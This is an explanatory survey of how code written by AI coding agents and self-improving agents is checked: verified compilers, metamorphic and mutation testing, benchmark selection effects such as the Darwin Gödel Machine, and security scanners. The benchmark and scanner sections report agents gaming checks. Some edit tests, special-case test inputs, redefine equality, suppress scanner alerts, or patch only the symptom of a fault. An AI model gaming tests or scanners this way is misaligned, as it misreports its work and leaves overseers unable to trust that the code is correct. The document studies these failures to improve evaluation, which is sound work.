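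The study included CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert generate wrong code, all in the unproved part that first processes the source. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, caught these errors. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the part that first processes the source, partly in response to the bug reports.

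Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. They found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested, and by early 2011 they couldn't find any wrong-code errors in its development version. This is strong evidence that proofs prevent real faults. It also shows that the remaining faults are in the unproved parts and the assumptions.

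### CakeML and Milawa

CakeML, a language based on Standard ML, has a verified compiler whose proof covers more than CompCert's did in 2011. Its developers used HOL4 to prove that the generated machine code behaves as the source program requires, and their proofs include the parser and the type checker. They also ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4's logic, which gave them a correctness theorem for the compiler's own machine code. This theorem rules out the kind of mismatch between source and executable that Thompson exploited.

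They still have to assume that HOL4's kernel is sound, that their models of the processors match real chips, and that the operating system and the code for input and output behave as described. The theorem also allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory.

Milawa is closer to a self-improving agent, because it replaces its own proof checker. Jared Davis designed it to start with a simple checker that accepts only very small steps. A user can install a more capable checker after using the current one to prove that

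if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ has a proof that the original checker accepts.

Each new checker can take larger proof steps, which makes the next proof shorter. Davis took Milawa through a series of these replacements, so Milawa is a working example of a program that changes its own core only after a proof.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proofs show only that a new checker adds no new theorems, not that the theorems are true. If Milawa's original rules were inconsistent, it could approve any replacement. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4, which has a stronger logic, to prove that Milawa's rules are sound, that its kernel of about 1,700 lines follows them, and that Milawa proves only true statements when it runs on a particular verified Lisp system. Their result depends on HOL4 and on a model of the processor.

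### Axon, a verified compiler written by an agent

Axon, the compiler that Rinard supervised, translates a small language inspired by Fortran into ARM code. Claude Code wrote it in 34 days using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. About 31,000 of its 38,000 lines are theorems and proofs, but the definition of the source language, which serves as the specification, takes only about 200. Rinard didn't read the verified code. He scanned the specification and the unproved parts and judged them broadly plausible, without auditing them rigorously.

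The main theorem is that a compiled program does only what its source allows. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem establishes that Axon compiles every well-formed program. The agent didn't prove the optimisations correct. Each optimisation rewrites a program to run faster and produces a certificate explaining why the new version behaves like the old one. A checker that has been proved correct tests the certificate and discards the new version if the certificate fails. A faulty optimisation can therefore leave a program slower than it could be, but can't make it incorrect. As with Blum and Kannan's checkers, the guarantee comes from checking each result.

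Proofs and tests caught different faults during development. One proof failed because the compiler generated no instructions for a particular way of copying a floating-point number. Tests revealed that the compiler was using a register that macOS reserves. A proof could easily have missed this, because the restriction comes from the operating system and isn't part of the processor model.

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, July 2026) reports that a newer version of the agent tested Axon on random programs and repaired the faults it found.

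| Component | Status | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the source language | Specification | Not a target |
| Translation to assembly code | Proved | None |
| Certificate checker | Proved | 8 |
| Optimisations and their certificates | Checked on every run | 6 |
| Processor model and assembly printer | Unproved | 5 |
| Parser and source printer | Unproved | 4 |

The certificate checker had been proved correct but still needed repairs because it rejected valid certificates. Its correctness theorem permits such rejections. One of the optimisation faults let a pass overwrite a value that the program still needed, but the checker had been correctly discarding the result.

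The unproved parts did worse in testing. Of the first 8,200 random assembly programs, 82 per cent exposed a fault in the processor model or the printer. Because their instructions were combined at random, this isn't the failure rate for compiled programs. Still, the processor model compared floating-point numbers as if they were integers, which reverses the order of negative numbers. The agent had completed its proofs despite this error, because the kernel can't check whether the model matches the chip. In the first test of the parser, all 13.8 million programs failed because the source printer and the parser used different formats for declaring variables.

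The agent had to update the proof whenever it repaired proved code, as it did in all eight repairs to the certificate checker. The largest repair added 31 lines of code and 196 lines of proof, took 79 minutes and cost about $44. Lean then checked the new proof, so nobody had to trust the agent's own judgment that it was correct. The repair to floating-point comparison also reworded an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Rinard reports that the main theorems didn't change and that the agent added no new axioms. The reworded axiom has to be tested against the chip itself, and 4,600 further random programs showed no disagreement between the chip and the repaired model.

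Rinard also considered reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the known tests but doesn't work more generally. The agent could have tailored the compiler to the 24 benchmark programs that guided Axon's development, but he found no evidence that it had. A modest number of local repairs also stopped the failures on newly generated programs, and he judged the repaired code to be general when he examined it.

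The reasoning is sound, but it covers one compiler for a small language, and the agent also wrote the test generators. The number of rejected certificates was also an imperfect measure of success. One repair stopped the rejections by making the compiler skip an optimisation in difficult cases. Rinard considers this a reasonable engineering decision, since the checker was already discarding the optimisation in those cases, but the repair counted as a success without making the compiled programs any faster.

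## Tests and benchmarks

Unlike a compiler, a test runs the program on a chosen input and compares what it does with what it should do. The guessing edit tool is wrong only in its behaviour, so a test on the right file would expose the fault. But someone has to choose that file and know what the tool should do with it.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides whether a program behaves correctly on a given input. The simplest oracle is a stored answer. A test might give the edit tool a file that contains `timeout = 30` once, ask it to change 30 to 300, and compare the result with a corrected file a programmer prepared in advance.

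Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that many programs have no practical oracle. People write some programs to find answers they don't know, and other programs produce more output than anyone can check. She also discussed testers who misunderstand what the program should do. All three problems occur in core code. Nobody knows the ideal set of files for a context routine to show the model, nobody reads every line of a week's logs, and an agent that has misunderstood its edit tool will repeat the misunderstanding in the expected answers it writes.

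*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, groups oracles by where their standard comes from. The standard may be a specification or related evidence, such as documentation, other runs or the program's previous version. Some oracles need no knowledge of the program's purpose because they detect failures such as crashes, which are almost always wrong. If no other oracle is available, a person has to judge the program's behavior.

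Watching for crashes takes almost no effort, but the guessing tool doesn't crash. An assertion, which is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false, can catch more. The edit tool could assert, just before it writes, that it will change only one passage, but the guessing tool satisfies that assertion even when it edits the wrong timeout. An assertion that only one passage could match would stop it, but anyone who thought of writing that assertion would probably have noticed the fault already.

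### Tests that compare two runs

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, checks how two outputs relate to each other instead of checking either one against a known answer. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still test a sine function, because sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*) must be equal.

Suppose the edit tool already has three tests. One checks that the tool replaces the old text when it occurs once in the file. The other two check that it returns an error when the text is absent or occurs twice. The agent adds a fourth test for its new feature, in which the model leaves the spaces out of the old text and only one passage in the file matches when spaces are ignored. The guessing tool passes all four tests because none of the files contains two passages that differ only in whitespace.

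A metamorphic test can fill this gap. Let *f* be a file, *o* a single line of old text and *n* the new text. Let *p* be some extra lines, none of which contains *o* exactly. The relation is:

if edit(*f*, *o*, *n*) succeeds and produces the file *g*,
then edit(*p* + *f*, *o*, *n*) must produce *p* + *g* or return an error.

Adding lines at the top of a file may make the tool refuse an edit, but it must not change which line the tool edits. Suppose *f* is the branch that runs tests, with its indented `timeout = 30`, and the model asks to replace `timeout=30`. The guessing tool changes that line. The test then adds the routine for ordinary commands, which has its own `timeout = 30`, above the branch and repeats the request. The tool fails the test because it now changes the added line instead of the one in the branch.

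| Edit tool | Three existing tests | Test of missing spaces | Metamorphic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (exact match only) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Guessing (first rough match) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Tolerant, but only of a unique match | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Refuses every edit | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The metamorphic test didn't require anyone to write down the correct output. It also accepts the tolerant tool that requires a unique match, even though the strict specification would reject that tool. But a tool that rejects every edit also passes, so the test can only supplement ordinary tests.

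How quickly testing exposes the fault depends on *p*. Random English sentences would probably never expose it, but a generator that copies lines from the file and changes their indentation would do so quickly, even if its author had never thought of this fault.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how sensitive a test suite is to faults. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and runs the suite on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is

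killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it. Because of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to estimate the number or inspect the survivors.

One mutant of the guessing tool replaces the last rough match instead of the first. It passes all four tests, so the suite doesn't check which rough match the tool replaces. The mutation program found this gap without any information about timeouts or users.

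The agent could realise that neither choice is safe and make the tool refuse ambiguous edits. Or it could add a test that requires the first match, which would kill the mutant and raise the score but make the tests enforce the fault. A surviving mutant shows that the tests leave some behaviour unchecked, but someone still has to decide what the code should do. Mutation testing also alters only existing code, so it may not reveal that the tool needs a check its author never wrote.

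Tests like these work well for an edit tool, whose output depends only on its input. They are less useful for a change to a prompt or to the context routine, which matters only for how it affects the model's behavior over many tasks. Developers evaluate those changes with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a way to score each one. Benchmark scores measure whether the agent performs better than before, which is the second sense of "correct".

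### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known self-improving agent that relies on benchmarks. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that each change helps. Zhang and colleagues consider this impossible in practice for most changes, so their system tries each change and measures the result.

The system starts with one coding agent written in Python. It has a tool for running commands and a basic edit tool that can only overwrite whole files. The model stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system makes a new agent as follows:

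1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the resulting agent on a benchmark.
5. If the new agent compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

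The chance of an agent becoming a parent depends on its benchmark score α, between 0 and 1, and its number *n* of working children. Its weight is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that scores 20 per cent and has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to build on the weaker agent. Weak agents stay available because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects, includes two such dips.

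Agents are evaluated in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40 per cent of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

The archive also makes a false acceptance less harmful, because the old agent remains and a bad descendant is only one of the possible parents. The agents can't change the rules for keeping the archive or picking parents. But the benchmark isn't fully separate from the process that writes the changes, because when o1 diagnoses a failure on SWE-bench, its prompt includes the hidden tests for that task and their results. o1 is instructed to propose a general improvement rather than a fix for one repository, which reduces the risk of tailoring an agent to the benchmark but doesn't remove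 it.

### Results and comparisons

The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The experiments date from 2025 and mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so the scores are far below what current models achieve. They are still useful for comparing the system with versions that lack one of its parts.

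| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Only 51.3 per cent of the agents that the full system produced on SWE-bench could still edit code. The version without an archive made almost no progress, which suggests that being able to return to earlier agents matters a great deal when changes often fail.

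In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe a system that always builds on its best version so far, judged by accuracy, cost and speed. Its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent, although three successive versions near the end scored 44, 27 and 53 per cent.

Many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes were general features that human engineers also build, such as viewing selected lines of a file, editing by string replacement, and having a model choose the best of several attempts. The starting agent was deliberately basic, so some of the gain came from adding features that were already common elsewhere.

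Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements transferred. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2 per cent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, against 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. The SWE-bench gain was larger when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0 per cent with the starting code and 59.5 per cent with the evolved code. But the code evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini helped other models very little on that benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8. The SWE-bench improvements look general, while many of the Polyglot ones may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

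### Does a better coder make better changes to itself?

The system scores agents on other people's software, then relies on them to rewrite their own code. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and therefore a better ability to self-modify. This assumption is plausible because an agent's core code is ordinary code.

A comparison run in which the starting agent wrote every change supports the assumption. Only 32.5 per cent of the new agents in that run could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent when evolved agents changed themselves, and the best SWE-bench score was 11 points lower. But self-improvement also requires choosing a worthwhile change, and here o1 did that, using instructions that the agents couldn't edit.

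A later paper, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), argues that the assumption is unlikely to hold outside coding. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own program. The researchers took agents that versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved to review papers and design rewards for robots, and had them try to improve another agent at grading mathematics. The median improvement over 50 rounds was about zero. The *Hyperagents* system, in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, did much better in the same test.

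A coding benchmark may not test the abilities that matter most for core code. A SWE-bench task ends when the agent submits its patch, so the agent can score well without considering how the patch will affect later work.

### The luck of the best score

A search that tries many variants and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one that was lucky. If an agent's true success rate is *q*, its score on *m* randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of

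√(*q*(1 − *q*) / *m*).

For an agent with a 40 per cent success rate tested on 60 tasks, the standard error of the score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or 6.3 percentage points. Suppose a search produces 80 variants that all have this success rate. If their scores were independent, the highest would be about 2.4 standard errors above the average. The highest-scoring variant would therefore appear to solve about 55 per cent of tasks, 15 points above the average, although it was no better than the others.

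The real effect is usually smaller because all the variants attempt the same tasks. Suppose every variant always solves 12 of the 60, never solves 24, and has an even chance on each of the other 24. The average is still 40 per cent, but the standard error of each variant's score falls to 4.1 points, and the margin the winner gains by luck falls to about 10. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had fewer competitors, since nearly half the new agents couldn't edit code.

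Testing the winner on new tasks corrects for this. Its luck on the first 60 gives it no advantage on the next 140, so its expected score there is 40 per cent again, with a standard error of 4.1 points. The correction is only partial if the final score includes the original tasks, because a lucky 15-point margin on 60 tasks still adds 4.5 points to the average over 200. If developers keep using the same new tasks to choose between candidates, those tasks become part of the search.

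The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench is too large to be explained by selecting an agent that scored well by luck. On Polyglot, the selected agent's score dropped from 38.0 per cent on the 50 search tasks to 30.7 per cent on the full set, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. A lucky score on the search tasks would lead to such a drop, but so would adaptation to those 50 tasks. Consistent results across runs don't rule out luck, because each run selects its own top scorer and luck can raise the score of every agent selected this way. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

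Scores can also be lower on new tasks because those tasks are harder. In five runs of the *Hyperagents* system, Zhang and colleagues found a median score of 34.0 per cent on the search tasks and 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. But the starting agent had also scored lower on the full benchmark, with 8.4 per cent against 14.0 per cent on the search tasks, so the search tasks may have been easier for it. A fair comparison therefore requires testing the starting agent on the new tasks as well.

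Small benchmarks can also miss rare faults. In the earlier example, the guessing tool spoiled 5 of 1,000 tasks. A random sample of 60 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 200 has a 37 per cent chance. The metamorphic test finds the fault in two runs of the tool.

Too little testing can also cause false rejections. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's instructions into four parts and evolved them with a small model on simulated household tasks. When they split 64 trial runs among the four parts, the 16 runs for each were too few for the search to accept any change, and the agent's success rate of 65.7 per cent was statistically indistinguishable from the original 64.2. When they used 32 runs on the part that tells the agent how to monitor and correct itself, success rose to 76.1 per cent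 on unseen tasks. A second attempt with 64 runs reached 72.4 per cent, a gain that wasn't quite statistically significant.

### Faults in the benchmark

The calculations so far assume that each task is scored correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened problems, to avoid unsolvable tasks. Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

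The audit targeted the problems most likely to be faulty, so this figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem is sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent, are flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. So if a test demands a detail missing from the task description, an agent that solves the problem from scratch may fail while one that remembers the original solution passes. A search for higher scores could then favour changes that help the model recall old solutions.

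Tests can also pass incorrect code. Zhi Chen and Lingxiao Jiang (2024) examined 4,892 patches that ten leading agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Even the patches that passed often changed different files and functions than the project's developers had, which Chen and Jiang took as a sign that the tests cover too little. A patch can differ from the developers' version and still be correct, and the agents are now old, but the tests alone can't show which of these patches were good. Maintainers also reject some patches that pass every test.

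Zhou and colleagues point out that developers may use the same or related tasks to suggest changes, select among them and report the final result. An agent can then adapt to the evaluator and appear to have made general progress. They recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy under the same conditions, on tasks that were not used to suggest or select changes, and reporting costs and new failures along with gains.

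### More attempts or a better agent?

A search over agents also uses a lot of computing power, which could instead give the original agent more attempts at each task. A fair test therefore has to give both approaches the same amount of computing power. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, by allowing each method five attempts per task. The table shows average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

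| Use of the budget | With the task's tests | Without tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by the original agent | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Five separate attempts, keeping the best | 82.0% | 72.3% |
| One solution, revised repeatedly | 76.9% | 69.3% |
| Core code revised separately for each task | 75.5% | 71.8% |
| Core code evolved across all tasks | 69.7% | 67.4% |

Simple repeated attempts did best on average both with and without tests, although revising the core code for each task worked slightly better for Opus 4.6 when there were no tests. Without tests, the search relied on the model's own judgement of its work, and evolving GPT-5.4's core code across all tasks lowered its score from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent.

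The comparison with tests is somewhat unfair to evolution, because keeping the best of five attempts requires tests for that task, whereas improved core code could help on later tasks that have no tests. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved core code on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after evolution. With only 34 tasks and two runs per model, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but it provides no evidence that the changes were generally useful.

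Results on long games were much better. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, letting Opus 4.8 revise its tools, skills and notes as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents that couldn't make these revisions had the same number of actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the games leave more room for improvement, depend more on good tools and give more detailed feedback. The agents adapted to one game at a time, so the result doesn't show that a change made for one game would help in another.

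*HarnessFlow* (2026) reports that a newer search method scores 6.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than an earlier one, Meta-Harness, when both test 15 candidates. This is evidence that the newer method searches better, but it doesn't address the objection about repeated attempts, because both methods evolve core code.

### Passing the tests against the specification

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They either altered one expected answer or added a second test that contradicted the first, so that no program could pass both without exploiting the tests. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions.

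GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. The second figure is clearer evidence of gaming, because an agent might honestly take a single odd test as a more precise statement of what the user wants, but it can't do so when two tests disagree. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of short, single-function problems with one altered answer.

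Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, gave different answers to repeated calls, or redefined when two values count as equal. The last three methods leave the test files unchanged, so a gate that only checks those files for edits won't detect them. According to *Truthgate* (2026), SWE-bench runs its tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, so an agent trying to game the score controls what is being tested.

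Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but didn't stop the other methods of gaming. Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. Letting agents stop and report that a task was faulty cut GPT-5's rate of gaming on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording of the instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent.

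These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, suggests that the wider problem remains. It gave agents long programming tasks with visible tests of each feature on its own, then used hidden tests that combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure gaming, but it may also include honest mistakes, since a weaker model could do its best and still write features that don't work together. The distinction matters little for an adoption gate, because the visible tests would let the faulty program through in either case.

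Someone other than the agent may also have tampered with the benchmark. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that corrupted benchmarks can, under some conditions, leave lasting insecure habits in self-improving coding agents. Whoever runs the adoption gate therefore needs to know where its tests came from and who can change them.

An agent still needs tests it can see, because they help it find and fix its mistakes. The gate can use a second set of tests that the agent can neither see nor alter, and replace the tasks in that set before repeated use leads the search to optimize for them. The hidden tests for the edit tool should include files with near-identical lines.

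## Static analysers and security scanners

Like a type checker, a static analyser checks code without running it, so it needs no inputs and can cover branches that no test reaches. A security scanner is a static analyser that looks for known kinds of weakness, such as a command that an attacker could alter.

### How a scanner works

The simplest scanners match patterns. A rule describes code that is often dangerous, such as a call that passes a string to the operating system's shell, and the scanner raises an alert wherever it finds such code. Bandit, a scanner for Python, works this way. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that alerts are easy to give to a model as feedback because each one names a line and a rule.

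A pattern rule can't show whether an attacker controls the string. Data-flow tracking tries to find out. Suppose one of an agent's tools downloads a web page, takes a file name from it and runs a shell command on that file. Whoever wrote the page could hide a second command in the file name. The scanner looks for this in four steps:

1. It marks the downloaded text as untrusted.
2. It follows the text through assignments, function calls and string operations, and marks every value that depends on it.
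3. It removes the mark if a value passes through a function that makes it safe.
4. It raises an alert if a marked value reaches a sensitive operation, in this case the shell.

CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, supports data-flow tracking. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how it converts source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs, then runs a query for each type of weakness.

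Data-flow tracking is hard to apply to agents because untrusted text goes into the model and the model's reply determines the next command. A scanner that treats the reply as safe stops tracking the untrusted text at that point, while one that treats the reply as untrusted flags every command the agent runs, because the model chooses them all.

Other scanners check a program's dependencies, the outside libraries it uses, against public lists of known vulnerabilities. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) cites an entry for the agent framework PraisonAI that covers versions from 4.5.139 up to but not including 4.6.32. The entry describes a way around the fix for an earlier vulnerability, so a scanner whose list contained only the earlier entry would have missed it, and users would have had false reassurance. Another entry, for a file-writing tool in the framework CrewAI, identifies the code change that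 fixes the problem but not a fixed release, so a scanner has no version number to treat as safe.

### Soundness and completeness

An analyser is sound for a kind of fault if it flags every program that has the fault, so any program it doesn't flag is free of that fault. It is complete if it flags only programs that have the fault, so every alarm is real. Some writers on bug-finding tools swap the two terms. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that flags every program is sound and one that flags nothing is complete. By Rice's theorem, no analyser that always finishes can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial property of what programs compute.

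Most security scanners both raise false alarms and miss real problems. For example, a rule against shell calls raises a false alarm when the command is a fixed string that nobody can alter, and it misses a call made through a name that the program assembles while running. Designers could make the scanner flag everything it can't follow, but programmers would then get so many false alarms that they might stop using it. Designers could also have it check more of the possible paths through the code, but large programs have too many to check in a reasonable time. They therefore accept some errors of both kinds.

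### How much an alarm or a silence shows

Even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if few changes introduce vulnerabilities. For example, if 20 of 1,000 changes introduce a vulnerability, a scanner that catches 12 of them and flags 5 per cent of the clean changes will raise 49 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Clean changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
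| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 61 alarms, or about 20 per cent, point to a real vulnerability. That is ten times the original 2 per cent, so an alarm is a good reason to look closely at a change. When the scanner raises no alarm, the chance of a vulnerability falls from 2 to about 0.9 per cent. More than 99 per cent of the changes that pass are clean, mostly because 98 per cent of all changes were clean to begin with.

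Real scanners can do worse. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used scanner, with human review of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each programming task targeted one type of weakness, and the reviewers found that weakness in 39 per cent of the programs.

| Scanner | Share of vulnerable programs it flagged | Share of its alarms that were real |
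|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both flagged the program | 30% | 76% |

These figures imply that about 32 per cent of the programs CodeQL passed were vulnerable, so a pass lowered the risk by only seven percentage points. The share of alarms that were real, 67 per cent in the last column, also depends on how common vulnerabilities were. If only 2 per cent of changes were vulnerable and CodeQL flagged the same proportions of vulnerable and safe code, about 6 per cent of its alarms would be real.

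The two scanners often flag the same programs. Both flagged the same 30 per cent of the vulnerable programs, whereas the overlap would be about 18 per cent if their detections were independent. Running both and acting on either alarm would find 58 per cent, only four percentage points more than Semgrep alone. The reviewers checked each program only for its target weakness, so the results don't cover other weaknesses in the same code.

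### Fixing the fault or quieting the tool

An agent can use an alert to find a possible fault and repair it. It can't learn much from a report with no alerts, because the code may be safe, no rule may cover the fault, or the scanner may have failed to trace the data through the code. An agent that aims for a report with no alerts can get one without making the code safer.

The most direct way to clear an alert without fixing the code is to suppress it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classifies each warning from a Java scanner as real or false, then fixes the real ones and suppresses the false ones. In that scanner, a short comment turns off all warnings on a line, and an annotation can turn off a rule for a whole class. The agent's instructions favour the comment because the annotation would also hide warnings about code added later. Suppressing false alarms is legitimate,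 but if the agent classifies a real alarm as false, the suppression hides the fault from later scans too. A program that decides whether to adopt a change should therefore report new suppressions, just as it should report new exemptions from type checking.

An agent can also change the code just enough to remove the symptom. *PatchBench* (2026) asked agents to repair vulnerabilities and gave them, for each one, an attack that crashed the program. Of the GPT-5.6 Sol patches that stopped that attack, 81 failed further tests with related attacks or harmless inputs. In 41 of these, the agent had added an incomplete check near the crash. Other patches deleted the operation that crashed or the whole feature. The agents were responding to a crash, but an agent could remove a scanner's warning in the same ways.

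Agents don't always do this. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini write programs and revise them over five rounds, using a different source of feedback each time. They then used hidden tests to check whether the programs both worked and were secure. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Programs it judged secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
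|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that read the code | +16.0 | No improvement |
| A model that wrote attacks and expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |

FALCON, the researchers' own system, attacks the program and evaluates what happens when it runs. CodeQL's feedback produced a small but real improvement, while the two signals that relied most on a model's judgement showed progress that didn't appear in the hidden tests. Scanner alerts are therefore useful for repair. But when Le and colleagues trained models on different signals, those that learned to satisfy a static analyser did worse on hidden tests than those trained with FALCON.

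### Insecure patches that pass their tests

Functional tests can't make up for what a scanner misses unless someone writes them with an attacker in mind. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 150 Python tasks that involved known types of weakness. This produced 1,030 valid traces, each the record of one framework's attempt at one task. They found 252 patches that passed the available functional checks but that either Bandit or a formula for estimating risk had flagged. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 as insecure; the other 82 were false alarms.

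In 82 of the 170 confirmed cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In one of these, it was supposed to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In another 36 cases, the agent added a protection that an attacker could bypass, and in 52 it introduced a new weakness, such as a password written into the code. Some of the new weaknesses were in configuration files and build scripts that nobody had asked for, so a scan has to cover every file the agent produces.

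Four of the frameworks divided the work among several agents, often including a reviewer. Reviewers rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases. In one case, the planner did not restrict which folders a program could read, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that it was complete. Zhou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that neither tests nor model review reliably catches such faults.

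The study shows that insecure patches can get past both, but not how often. Bai and colleagues selected patches that had passed the functional checks, so by definition the tests had missed every confirmed case. If a reviewer caught a weakness and the programmer fixed it, the final patch wouldn't be among the 170. The researchers didn't examine the patches that neither Bandit nor the formula flagged, so 170 out of 1,030 is a minimum. The labels also involved some judgement, since a second researcher who checked 35 cases agreed with the first on 28. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models.

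### Functional and secure success measured separately

Newer models still write a lot of insecure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. For each vulnerability, the agent had to write the affected function in one task, the whole file in another and a larger part of the project in a third. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack succeeded against it.

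The six models produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1 per cent, and the others in 16.4 to 24.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult vulnerabilities, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary code. They are still strong evidence that passing functional tests is a poor indicator of security.

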